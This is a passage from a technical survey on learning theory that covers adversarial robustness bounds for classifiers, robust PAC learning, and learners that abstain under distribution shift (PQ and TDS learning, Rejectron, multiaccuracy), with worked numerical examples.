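The calculation starts with an error region made of the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000/2 = 50. Strings in the error region are more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so they have at most about 4,884 ones. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, and changing 116 ones to zeros brings any of them into the error region. Nearly all strings have close to 5,000 ones, a property called concentration of measure, so 116 flips cover a large part of the distribution even though 116 is small compared with 10,000.

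Other error regions of the same size are no harder to reach. In 1966, L. H. Harper proved an isoperimetric inequality showing that among all sets containing a given share of the strings, a ball around a single string has the fewest strings close to it. The strings with few ones form such a ball around the string of all zeros. Other shapes can be much easier to reach. For example, the strings that begin with seven ones make up 0.8% of the total, but exactly half of all strings are within three flips of that set.

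From this inequality, Diochnos and colleagues derived a theorem that holds for every target function and every model with an error μ above zero, provided that D is uniform over strings of n bits. For large n, the share of strings within r flips of an error is at least about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + 2r/√n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1%, the share reaches one half at r = 1.17√n and 99% at r = 2.34√n. A version that holds for every n gives a slightly larger distance, 152 flips instead of 116 for 10,000 bits.

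Lowering the error rate helps little. If the model is wrong on one string in a million, half of all strings are still within about 238 flips of an error. If it is wrong on one in a trillion, the distance is about 352 flips. The theorem applies to any model that makes at least one error.

The assumption about D rules out the distributions that produce images or voices, as Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge, but the theorem does cover arithmetic on random binary numbers. Suppose a model multiplies two 5,000-bit numbers and gets 1% of the products wrong. For at least half of all pairs, flipping at most about 116 bits is enough to reach a pair that the model gets wrong. The theorem shows only that these errors exist. An attacker still has to find them, and there are far too many ways to flip 116 of the 10,000 bits to try them all. A similar concentration effect causes the nearby errors on the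 two spheres.

### One changed bit, for every distribution

The theorem about uniform strings takes the error as given. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) asked whether a learner can make the exact-in-the-ball risk small at all. They kept the rules of PAC learning, under which the number of examples may grow only polynomially with n, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the learner must succeed for every distribution D. Almost nothing is learnable in this sense, even when the attacker may change only one bit.

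Their simplest example has two possible targets, one that outputs the first bit and one that outputs the second. If the first two bits are always equal under D, both targets fit every example, however many are collected. But flipping the first bit of any input from D makes the targets disagree, and whatever the model outputs there is wrong for one of them. The model's risks for the two targets must then add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Under PAC learning, either target would be an acceptable output, because both have zero error on D.

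The argument works even if D can produce every input. Suppose the first two bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.999999. They differ in about two examples in a million, so 10,000 examples have a 98% chance of containing no such example. Every input is still at most one bit flip from a disagreement.

Gourdeau and colleagues extend this to every nontrivial class. They call a class trivial if it has at most two functions, which give opposite outputs on every input, so that a single example identifies the target. Any other class contains two functions that agree on some input and disagree on another. Changing the first input into the second, one bit at a time, must at some step turn agreement into disagreement. The input just before that step is therefore one flip away from an input where the functions disagree. If D nearly always produces inputs that match it on the relevant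 bits, the examples will probably not reveal which function is the target, and the attacker needs only one flip. The probability of the other inputs can depend on n, so for any polynomial number of examples, D can be chosen to make that number insufficient.

The distribution is artificial, but ordinary gaps in training data can have the same effect. Suppose someone trains a multiplier only on squares, such as 357 × 357. The functions ab and (a² + b²)/2 agree on all of these examples. If one digit changes to give 357 × 457, the correct product is 163,149, but the other formula gives 168,149. Aguilar and colleagues' 2026 result on the sine and its Taylor polynomial also relies on two candidates that have nearly the same values on the data.

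### Conjunctions and the logarithmic threshold

Because some distributions make robust learning impossible, Gourdeau and colleagues next fixed the distribution D and studied monotone conjunctions, one of the simplest classes in learning theory. Under the uniform distribution, a learner can be robust against a number of flips proportional to log n. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough.

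The proof of the negative half again uses two targets. One is the conjunction of 20 bits, the other is the conjunction of 20 different bits, and the attacker can flip up to ten bits. A random string satisfies each target with probability 1 in 1,048,576. With 100,000 examples, there is an 83% chance that every output is 0 for both targets, in which case the learner cannot tell which target is correct. But 59% of random strings have at least ten ones among the second target's bits. In those strings, the attacker turns the remaining zeros among those bits into ones, so the second target outputs 1 while the first almost certainly still outputs 0. As before, any model is wrong about one of them, so its risk is at least 29% for at least one target.

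Allowing one more flip lets the attacker use conjunctions two bits longer, which random strings satisfy a quarter as often. In the later thesis, Gourdeau proves that the number of examples must exceed 2^(κr) for any κ below 2, once r and n are large enough. This bound is polynomial when r is log₂ n, where it stays below n², but it outgrows every polynomial when r grows faster than log n. Being accurate on average takes far fewer examples. The number needed for ordinary PAC learning grows only in proportion to n, and in the 20-bit case a model that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one input in a million.

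For the positive half, Gourdeau and colleagues show that the standard algorithm, which drops bits as it sees examples with output 1, is already robust. There are two cases:

- If the target has few relevant bits, examples with output 1 are common and the algorithm finds the target exactly. With n = 1,000 and ten relevant bits, about 23,600 examples are enough for 99% confidence.
- If the target has many relevant bits, the attacker almost never has enough flips to make it output 1. With 100 relevant bits and ten flips, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁷. The model requires all the bits that the target requires, and perhaps more, so it also outputs 0 throughout the ball.

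Targets of intermediate length require the most examples. With 20 relevant bits, the first argument requires about 24 million. In the general proof, the sample size under the uniform distribution can grow like (1/ε)^22. The proof establishes the threshold, but this bound, though polynomial, is useless as a practical estimate of how much training data is needed.

The positive result also holds for log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor. This excludes distributions in which two bits are always equal. Gourdeau defends the exclusion by arguing that an input on which two copies of the same feature differ may not be a meaningful instance of the problem. That is reasonable when the feature is a person's height, recorded twice, but 357 × 457 has a correct answer even if the two factors are equal in every training example.

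| Target class | Distribution | Flips that efficient learners can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | every D | 0 |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | proportional to log n |
| Decision lists | log-Lipschitz | proportional to log n |
| Parities | log-Lipschitz | any number |
| Majorities of a subset of the bits | uniform | any number |

Decision lists are chains of if-then rules. Parities tolerate any number of flips because, as explained earlier, a parity with low enough average error has no errors at all. The same is true of majorities, but not of a neural network that computes a function outside the class. For halfspaces, which include monotone conjunctions, the threshold is at most logarithmic, and Gourdeau leaves open whether it is that high.

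### What questions about nearby inputs add

When f has a program, the learner can query it for correct outputs, and this can remove the barrier. For monotone conjunctions over n bits, n membership queries are enough to identify the target exactly, so the result is correct on every input. The string of all ones always has output 1, and setting a single bit to 0 changes the output exactly when that bit is relevant. With 1,000 bits, 1,000 queries replace the millions of random examples.

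When the inputs are photographs, many of those a learner invents make no sense to the people who label them. Theorists therefore also study local membership queries, in which the learner may ask only about inputs within a given distance of a training example. General conjunctions may require some of the relevant bits to be 0 instead of 1. Gourdeau proved that, even with local queries, learning them robustly against r bit flips under the uniform distribution takes a number of examples or queries exponential in r.

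The proof counts the possibilities that each answer removes. It uses two separate sets of 2r bits, with one conjunction on each set. Each conjunction requires every bit in its set to have a particular value, 0 or 1, so there are 2^(4r) possible pairs of conjunctions. An answer of 0 rules out only one conjunction on each set, so it removes at most 2^(2r+1) pairs. For r = 10, there are about a trillion pairs, and an answer of 0 removes at most about two million of them. An answer of 1 would reveal much more, but the learner doesn't know where to look for one. The lower bound holds for any query distance because the right combination of 20 bits could be anywhere, including close to the example.

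*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a more powerful query, the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current model and a training example, and receives either confirmation that the model equals f everywhere in a ball around the example or a counterexample from that ball.

Robust learning for every D remains impossible if the learner's query ball is even one flip smaller than the attacker's. Suppose the attacker can flip five bits, the learner can query strings up to four flips away, and D always produces the string of all zeros. The conjunction of the first five bits and the conjunction of the first six both output 0 on every string with at most four ones, so no query can distinguish them. But they disagree on the string of five ones followed by zeros, which the attacker can reach.

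If the radii are equal, the learner can succeed for every D. The PAC bound for finite classes still holds, with the same number m of random examples, if we replace "wrong at x" with "wrong somewhere in the ball around x". The learner then has to find a model in the class that is correct throughout the ball around each example. For conjunctions on 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 1%, m is about 110,000, however many bits the attacker can flip.

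The learner starts with a conjunction that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, and so outputs 0 everywhere. Each counterexample contradicts at least one of the 2n requirements, and the learner removes those it contradicts, so there are at most 2n counterexamples. Later removals never introduce errors in a ball that an earlier query has confirmed, because they only bring the model closer to the target. The learner therefore makes at most m + 2n queries, or about 112,000.

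Learning halfspaces with real-valued inputs still takes only polynomially many examples, but it can take infinitely many queries. With a single input and an unknown cutoff, for instance, the counterexamples can keep moving closer to the cutoff without reaching it. Gourdeau and colleagues obtain a finite bound by limiting the attacker's precision.

The theory doesn't specify who answers these queries. The ball of strings within ten flips of a 1,000-bit string contains about 2.7 × 10²³ strings, too many to check one at a time. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an attacker could supply counterexamples in practice, which makes the method a form of adversarial training. However, an attacker can find errors in a ball but can't confirm that there are none. The limit of 2n counterexamples also depends on each one permanently removing a wrong requirement, and no such limit applied to the nine rounds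 of retraining in Go.

### Positive results under the constant-label definition

In contrast to the impossibility result for a single flipped bit, Omar Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for constant-in-the-ball robustness, any class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for every D. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of outputs. Their general bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in this dimension, and the learner may have to output a model from outside the class.

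The constant definition requires the same output on every input in the ball around x, so the learner can add all of those inputs to its training data with the label of x. Under the exact definition, that label determines the required output only at x. Copying the label of 11100 to its neighbours, for example, would add three false examples of majority to the training data.

The basic version of the positive result also assumes that some model has zero constant-in-the-ball risk. This requires that no ball around a likely input with output 0 overlaps a ball around a likely input with output 1. For parity on uniform strings, no model has risk near zero. Montasser and colleagues also cover cases where the assumption fails, but there they compare the learner with the model that has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk. For parity, that model can be one that ignores its input. These results are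 useful when small changes to the input should not change the output, but they don't guarantee that a model does arithmetic correctly.

### Enough data, too little computing power

In the cases so far, the learner lacked information, so unlimited computing power would not have helped. Gourdeau and colleagues' 2019 paper also shows that computation can be the obstacle even when the data are sufficient. It turns any class that is hard to learn into a task where perfect ordinary accuracy is easy and the data identify a robust model, but finding that model is as hard as the original problem.

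The method repeats each bit of the original input several times and appends the correct output as a final bit. With three copies, the input 101 with output 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. The new target function takes the majority vote in each group of three, applies the original function to the result and ignores the final bit. Flipping any one bit doesn't change its output, so the two definitions of robustness coincide here. A learner can get perfect accuracy on D by copying the final bit, but an attacker who flips that bit makes the model wrong every time. To be robust, the learner has to predict the output from the other bits, which means learning the original function.

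Parity on 100 bits shows how much this depends on the kind of learner. The copies and the final bit don't change the number of examples needed, and Gaussian elimination on the decoded bits still finds the parity almost at once. A learner restricted to statistical queries would find the parity as hard to learn as before, so it could do well on ordinary tests only by copying the final bit.

Making the original function hard for every efficient learner requires a stronger source of difficulty, such as cryptography. Suppose the output is one bit of a function with a secret key, designed so that nobody can distinguish its outputs from coin flips in a reasonable time without the key. Anyone with the key can compute the robust classifier quickly, and a learner with unlimited computing power could test every possible key against the examples. But an efficient learner that found a robust classifier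 could predict the function's outputs without the key, and so distinguish them from coin flips, which the function was designed to prevent.

In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn introduced the trick of hiding the label in the input, and proved that robust learning can be hard for statistical-query learners. With Yin Tat Lee, they constructed a task that is hard for all efficient learners if factoring large numbers is hard. Degwekar and colleagues needed to assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and they let the attacker change a larger part of the input. They also proved a kind of converse, that tasks with this gap can serve as building blocks for cryptography. Gourdeau and colleagues assumed only that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense, which may be an even weaker assumption.

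The cryptographic results don't explain why networks fail to learn multiplication and parity, because these functions contain no secret key and the methods for computing them are public. The hidden label is more relevant to practice, because a real dataset may contain a fragile feature that predicts the output perfectly in training, which lets a network fit the data without learning the rule.

### Stable networks outside the chosen architecture

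The same kind of fragile feature drives a theorem about neural networks by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. They construct targets that assign 0 or 1 to points in a cube with at least two dimensions, together with distributions that may depend on the target and on the size of the attacker's changes. They then fix the number of layers and units of a ReLU network and draw enough training and validation points. With high probability, three things are true:

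- Some network of the fixed size is correct on all the training and validation points.
- Every network of that size is unstable. For at least q of the points, a single arbitrarily small change to at most two coordinates leads to a wrong output.
- A network of another size is correct on all the points and in a small region around each of them.

A simplified example shows how a small network can fit the data even when being correct near each point requires a large one. Suppose the correct output depends only on the first coordinate and alternates between 0 and 1 across many narrow bands, while the second coordinate in the data is 0 when the output is 0 and one millionth when the output is 1. A tiny network can multiply the second coordinate by a million and get every point right, but changing that coordinate by one millionth makes the output wrong. A network that uses the first coordinate is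 stable, but it needs a bend between each pair of neighbouring bands, so its size must grow with the number of bands in the data.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that accurate and stable networks exist but that current methods do not find them, and that neither more data nor adversarial training can help if the architecture is fixed in advance. Calling this a failure of training is a little misleading, because the stable network is not among the networks that training can produce with that architecture, though a developer is free to use a larger one.

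A second theorem in the paper shows that, for some standard training problems, a network that nearly minimises the loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute such a network with probability better than 1/2.

The first theorem also needs a great many points before it applies. Their number must be at least a constant times

(q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯)^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. For a single layer of 100 units and q = 1, this is about 1,000 times the constant. For ten layers of 1,000 units each, it is about 10⁴⁵ times the constant, more points than anyone could collect. The theorem therefore says nothing about the stability of a deep network of ordinary size trained on a dataset of ordinary size.

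## Learners that decline to answer when the inputs have shifted

The robustness theorems above assume that an attacker can only choose inputs near those drawn from the training distribution D. In use, a model may face inputs from a very different distribution Q, while the target function f stays the same. No learner can be correct on every such Q, but a learner that is allowed to decline to answer can still make few errors.

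### The classical bound

Theorists usually study this problem for a learner that has labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from Q. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard bound in a modern form:

error on Q ≤ error on D + λ + disc(D, Q).

Here λ is the smallest total error, on D plus on Q, that any single function in the hypothesis class H achieves. The discrepancy compares the approximator h with every function g in H:

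disc(D, Q) = max over g in H of ( Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) ≠ g(x)] − Pr_{x∼D}[h(x) ≠ g(x)] ).

To prove the bound, let g be the function that achieves λ. On Q, h is wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds their rate on D by at most disc(D, Q). On D, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If f belongs to H, then λ is zero because f makes no errors, but the discrepancy can still make the bound useless. Suppose the two parities from the earlier case differ only in whether they use the last bit, and this bit is always 0 in training and always 1 under Q. The discrepancy is then 1, so the bound on the error is 100%, even if h is the right parity and makes no errors. The bound can indicate a possible failure, but not what the learner should do about it.

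The discrepancy is also hard to compute. The number of unlabelled inputs needed to estimate it depends only on the VC dimension of H, but Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that finding the function g that maximises it can take exponential time, even for halfspaces.

### Refusing where the data leave the answer open

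Suppose the training points lie between 0 and 1, with none between 0.4 and 0.6, and the outputs are 0 below this gap and 1 above it. If f must be a threshold function, which switches once from 0 to 1, the switch lies somewhere in the gap. If f may instead be an interval function, which outputs 1 between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere, the data also don't determine the right endpoint.

| Input | Possible outputs if f is a threshold | Possible outputs if f is an interval |
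|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

A learner's answer is safe when the functions that fit the training data agree at that input, so distance from the data is a poor guide. For example, a threshold learner can safely answer at x = 100, far from the data, but not at x = 0.5, in the middle of them.

Refusing to answer wherever two functions that fit the training data disagree would prevent all errors, but for many classes it would mean refusing almost everywhere. Suppose f outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 elsewhere, and all 1,000 training examples, spread over [0, 1], have output 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training points. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem by using the unlabelled test inputs. With 1,000 of them, the learner can refuse to answer in every gap that contains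 more than 20 and output 0 everywhere else. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 errors, or 2%. If the test distribution Q equals the training distribution D, the chance that any gap contains more than 20 test inputs is below 0.05%, so the learner will almost certainly answer them all. If an adversary finds one input that the model gets wrong and submits it 300 times, the learner refuses to answer in that gap.

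### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general version PQ learning, after their letters for the training and test distributions. The learner outputs an approximator h and a set S of inputs that it will answer. For every D, every Q and every f in the class, it must satisfy two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr_{x∼Q}[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

Pr_{x∼D}[x is not in S] ≤ ε

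The limit on refusals applies to D because no fixed limit is possible on Q. If Q and D have no inputs in common, the learner may have to refuse every input from Q. But if every input is at most ten times as likely under Q as under D, the learner refuses at most a fraction 10ε of inputs from Q.

With ε = 1%, a learner that refuses 99% of Q and gets every remaining input wrong still satisfies the condition on errors. Anyone who uses a learner that meets this condition therefore has to check its refusal rate before trusting its answers.

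Goldwasser and colleagues find S with an algorithm called Rejectron. It fits h to the labelled examples, then searches H for a function c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It refuses all inputs where c and h disagree, then searches again. It stops when no such c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, ignoring disagreements on inputs it already refuses.

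An ordinary training routine can carry out the search. The algorithm builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each of the n training inputs, labelled by h, and one copy of each test input it still answers, labelled with the opposite of h's label. The c it needs is the function in H that makes the fewest errors on this dataset.

The method works because f agrees with h on the training inputs and so is always a candidate for c. When the search stops, h therefore differs from f on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting refused ones. Each round adds more than a fraction ε of the test inputs to those refused, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. If H has VC dimension d, a function that agrees with h on n training examples usually disagrees with it on at most about d/n of D, ignoring logarithms. Together, the rounds refuse at most about d/(nε) of D. Setting ε = √(d/n) makes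 the bounds on errors and refusals both of order √(d/n).

This is slower than ordinary learning without shift, where the error falls like d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better on some classes. For thresholds, their bound requires about 1.2 million labelled examples, and as many unlabelled ones, to keep refusals below 1% and errors below 2% with 99% confidence. For ordinary PAC learning, about 530 examples are enough to keep errors below 1% with the same confidence. But a similar guarantee to theirs holds even when an adversary chooses the whole test set after studying h.

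A variant called URejectron uses no training labels, so it can accompany any separately trained classifier. It looks for pairs of functions that agree with each other on the training inputs but not on the test inputs. It may refuse more than it needs to. Suppose the threshold learner's data also leave out the range from 0.8 to 0.9. The outputs on both sides of that range are 1, so the learner could answer there. URejectron can't distinguish this range from the one where the output changes, because it doesn't use the labels.

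### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron's search requires the function with the fewest errors even when no function in H fits the dataset perfectly, which is NP-hard for very simple classes. In search of faster algorithms, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced TDS learning ("testable learning with distribution shift") in 2024. A TDS learner has the same data as a PQ learner but makes only one decision. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs h. With probability at least 1 − δ:

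- if the learner accepts, then Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε;
- if Q = D, the learner accepts.

Suppose the task is to learn a threshold with ε = 1%, and 95% of the test inputs are at x = 100 and 5% are at x = 0.5. A PQ learner can answer at 100 and refuse at 0.5, but a TDS learner has to reject the whole test set.

A PQ learner is easy to turn into a TDS learner, which accepts the test set if the PQ learner refuses few of its inputs. Klivans and colleagues proved that a TDS learner can also be turned into a PQ learner with only polynomially more time and data. This is surprising because a TDS learner accepts or rejects the test set as a whole, which seems to reveal nothing about which inputs are at fault.

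The algorithm first runs the TDS learner on D and Q. If the learner reliably accepts, its h is good enough to answer every input. If it often rejects, whether it accepts depends on which distribution supplied the test inputs, because it would almost always accept inputs from D. Suppose it takes 1,000 test inputs and accepts 99% of the time when they come from D but 98% when they come from Q. Replacing the inputs from D with inputs from Q one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by one percentage point in total, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.001 points or more. If the algorithm holds the other 999 inputs fixed, the TDS learner becomes a very weak test of whether a single input came from D or Q.

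Boosting combines many weak tests into a strong one. Common boosting methods such as AdaBoost reweight the inputs between rounds, which is a problem here because the TDS learner might accept the reweighted data. It would then return a hypothesis h that may be inaccurate on Q itself, instead of a new test.

Klivans and colleagues instead adapt a method from 2005 that sends each input down through a grid of nodes. At each node, a weak test moves inputs that look like training data to the right more often than others. If the TDS learner uses m inputs, then after T levels this drift separates the two distributions by an amount of order T/m, while chance moves individual inputs by only about √T. The drift dominates once T is well above m². Before adding a test at a node, the algorithm checks the parts of D and Q that reach it:

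- If the TDS learner accepts them, the final model answers there, using the h that the learner outputs.
- If hardly any training inputs reach the node, the model refuses to answer there.
- If hardly any test inputs reach it, the model may give any answer, because errors there barely count.

If an input reaches the bottom of the grid on the right-hand side, the learner answers; if it does so on the left, the learner declines. The method in the proof runs in polynomial time but is impractical, because the grid has at least 4.6 million levels when m = 1,000 and ε = 1%.

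### Why refusing can be harder than learning

Because of this equivalence, TDS learning is also hard wherever PQ learning is. Adam Tauman Kalai and Varun Kanade showed in 2021 that PQ learning conjunctions is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas. A DNF formula is a set of conjunctions joined by "or", such as (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and not x₄). Whether any fast algorithm can learn DNF formulas is a long-standing open problem.

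A short proof connects the two problems. Suppose an unknown DNF formula with s conjunctions labels the examples. The PQ learner receives the inputs where the formula is false as training data, all with output 0, and the inputs where it is true as test data. Each of the s conjunctions fits the training data, and so does a conjunction that is never true, such as "x₁ and not x₁". Any of these could be f, so the learner's guarantee has to hold for all of them. Whenever the learner answers 0 on a test input, it is wrong for at least one of the s conjunctions, and whenever it answers 1, it is wrong for the conjunction that is never true. It can therefore answer at most a fraction (s + 1)ε of the test inputs, but it has to answer nearly all the training inputs. If ε is small enough, its refusals predict where the formula is true, so it has learned the formula.

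Conjunctions are halfspaces with a reasonable margin between the data and the dividing hyperplane. A margin usually makes halfspaces easier to learn, but it does not remove this obstacle. For halfspaces in general, TDS learning to accuracy ε is at least as hard as PAC learning the intersection of about 1/ε halfspaces, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for intersections of even two. A single halfspace is easy to PAC learn, so the difficulty comes from having to certify the answers.

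For parities, by contrast, if an input x is the sum modulo 2 of some training inputs, then f(x) is the sum modulo 2 of their outputs. Otherwise, two parities fit the data and disagree at x. Gaussian elimination quickly shows which case applies, so the learner can answer in the first case, refuse in the second, and never make a mistake. With 20 bits and 2,000 training examples, the chance that it refuses the next input from D is below 1%.

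These hardness results are conditional on open problems and concern learners that must succeed for every training distribution. If D is known to be Gaussian or uniform over bit strings, there are efficient TDS learners for halfspaces that make no assumptions about Q. It is not known whether PQ and TDS learning are still equivalent for a fixed D. For example, Klivans and colleagues report that constant-depth circuits on uniformly random bits have an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner.

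### Halfspaces with membership queries

Klivans and colleagues also showed how to avoid the hardness without any assumptions about D. Before seeing any test inputs, their learner makes membership queries, which ask for the function's output at inputs the learner chooses. These inputs can be anywhere in the space, unlike those of the local queries in the theory of robustness. For a threshold on a line, each query at the middle of the gap halves it. After 20 such queries, a gap that ran from 0.4 to 0.6 is about 0.0000002 wide.

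With several inputs, the halfspace is f(x) = sign(w·x), where w and x have length 1. An extra coordinate fixed at 1 allows for hyperplanes that miss the origin. The learner draws random points from a Gaussian with variance π/2 in each coordinate, queries their labels (+1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. By symmetry, the average approaches w as the number of points grows.

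Suppose the resulting estimate ŵ is within γ/3 of w. The learner answers sign(ŵ·x) whenever |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. Otherwise, it leaves x for later. Since w·x and ŵ·x differ by at most γ/3, every answer is correct, and the learner answers every x whose margin |w·x| is at least γ.

However, all the training points may lie very close to the hyperplane. For example, the points (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001) are on opposite sides of the horizontal axis but have margins of only about 0.001. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of 1,000 and rescaling the points to length 1 raises the margins to 0.71. A Forster transform does this in any number of dimensions by finding a linear map after which the rescaled points spread roughly evenly over all directions. With n coordinates, at least 1/(4n) of the points then have a margin of 1/(2√n) or more, whatever w is. If too many points lie in a smaller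 subspace for this to work, the algorithm handles that subspace first.

The learner answers the points with large margins, applies a new transform to the rest and repeats. After at most 4n·ln(2/ε) rounds, it has answered all but a fraction ε/2 of the training points. A test input goes through the same rounds until one produces an answer, and the learner refuses it if none does. With high probability, all of the learner's answers are correct, whatever Q is. This is stronger than the PQ guarantee, and the learner needs no test data to choose which inputs to refuse.

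The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the proof's constants are large. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 1%, the bound is up to about 2,100 rounds of 1.5 billion queries each. The target function must also have a defined output at every point of the space, not just at bit strings.

### Why queries do not help in testable learning

Queries are much less useful in testable learning, a related problem without distribution shift. There the learner relies on D having some property, such as being uniform. It must either reject or output a hypothesis nearly as accurate as the best one in H, and it must not reject if D has the property. The labels don't have to match any function in H.

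Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that queries can't make this task substantially faster than ordinary learning from random examples when D is known and the labels are arbitrary. Their proof uses the testable learner to detect whether labels have structure. In the simplest version, the inputs are uniformly random, and the labels are either coin flips or the values of some function g in H that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. The detector picks a random function r, keeps only the examples whose label equals r(x), and uses r to answer every query.

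If the labels are coin flips, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to output a hypothesis, and its error on new examples is close to 50%. If the labels match g, then g is correct on all the remaining examples, so the learner has to output an accurate hypothesis or reject, and either outcome shows that the labels are not random. Since the detector answered the queries with random bits, the procedure doesn't need access to f. Earlier results turn such a detector into a learner.

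This trick fails for halfspaces under distribution shift because a random function is almost never a halfspace. When f is known to be a halfspace everywhere, its value at a point far from the training data also restricts its values near that data. Klivans and colleagues present their result as a separation between TDS learning and testable learning, but much of the difference comes from assuming that f belongs to H.

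*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) shows that queries are still useful in testable learning. With queries, a testable learner for halfspaces or decision trees can output a hypothesis from the class it is learning, whereas previous testable learners for these classes output hypotheses of another form.

### When no function in the class is exactly right

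If H does not contain f, the term λ in the classical bound is above zero, and nobody can generally estimate it without labels from Q. Refusing to answer only partly solves this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best function in H is wrong on a fraction η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η. Ignoring constants, an unavoidable error rate of 1% can therefore lead to a combined rate of 10%.

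TDS learners also had a weak error guarantee in this case. The standard bound was λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any function in H achieves on D. Without any shift, λ is twice opt, so the bound is 3·opt + ε. If the best function is wrong on 5% of inputs, the learner may be wrong on 15%, whereas the usual goal in learning theory is little more than 5%.

Stavropoulos removes the opt term by measuring h differently. The shift multiaccuracy error is

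max over g in H of ( Pr_{x∼Q}[h(x) ≠ g(x)] − Pr_{x∼D}[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ).

If this is at most ε, then for each g, the rate at which h disagrees with g on the test inputs exceeds g's training error by at most ε. Applying this to the g that achieves λ shows that the error of h on Q is at most λ + ε. In the example without shift, the bound falls from 15% to 10%. When there is no shift, another reduction brings the error close to opt, which connects TDS learning to the ordinary theory for imperfect classes.

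The learner can estimate this quantity from the data it has, because the formula contains no labels from Q. It first trains h, which may be randomised, so that the expression is small when D replaces Q. This condition is called multiaccuracy and comes from research on complexity theory and algorithmic fairness. The learner then tests whether the discrepancy between D and Q is small and rejects the test set if it isn't. A common alternative reweights the training examples to resemble the test inputs, but this can increase λ by any amount undetected.

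The improved benchmark does not make learning faster. Stavropoulos proves that statistical-query algorithms need time at least d^(Ω(1/ε)) to learn halfspaces on d Gaussian inputs, so the exponent grows at least linearly in 1/ε. The λ term also remains and is unavoidable in the worst case.

### Requirements and tests on neural networks

PQ and TDS learning both require a class H that contains f and is small enough for the data to determine many of f's values. A large neural network can usually fit the data in many ways, so a learner that treats every fit as possibly correct will refuse most unfamiliar inputs. The required sample sizes are also impractically large. For a class with VC dimension one million, the bound for Rejectron requires about 2.3 trillion labelled examples to keep refusals below 1%.

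Methods that use unlabelled inputs are more useful when f is slow to compute, because if f has a fast program, it is simpler to label a sample of the test inputs and count the errors.

There have been few experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues tested Rejectron's approach on images of handwritten letters. In one experiment, the training set contained only lower-case letters and the test set also contained capitals. In another, the test set repeated images that the classifier got wrong. The simplest version of URejectron refused mostly capitals in the first experiment and mostly repeated errors in the second, and it was highly accurate on the images it answered. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) cites Rejectron as its main motivation and uses the idea to detect harmful shifts. The equivalence of PQ and TDS learning, the halfspace algorithm and the multiaccuracy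 benchmark are theoretical results. A halfspace is also only as complex as a single unit of a network.

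## Choosing training inputs and building in exact computation

Declining to answer is sensible when nobody can label the new inputs. A developer with a program for f can label any input, so they can instead choose the training inputs freely, train the model on its own mistakes, or leave part of the calculation to code that is already exact.

### Training on inputs unlike the test inputs

Some of the results above suggest that a model can learn better from training data that doesn't resemble the inputs it will meet, although developers usually try to match the two. Strings with very few −1s made parity learnable, and adding rare strings fixed flip-flop errors better than adding typical ones. Those results could reflect a weakness of gradient descent, but Pérez-Guijarro showed that, if one-way functions exist, matching the two distributions isn't always best even when the developer may use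 the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution.

The proof starts from secret-key functions like those behind the hardness results for robust learning, with one function on n-bit strings for each n-bit key. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function at only n inputs, the strings that represent the numbers 0 to n − 1. The function now outputs the first bit of the key at the first of these inputs, the second bit at the second, and so on. The test inputs are uniformly random strings.

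For n = 100, a random string is one of the changed inputs with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁹. A learner trained on the test distribution will almost certainly never see any of them, so its predictions stay close to guessing. If the training examples are drawn only from the 100 changed inputs, 917 examples are enough to include all of them with 99% probability. The learner can then read off the key and compute f everywhere.

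The uniform examples don't lack information, but finding a function that fits them could mean trying every key.

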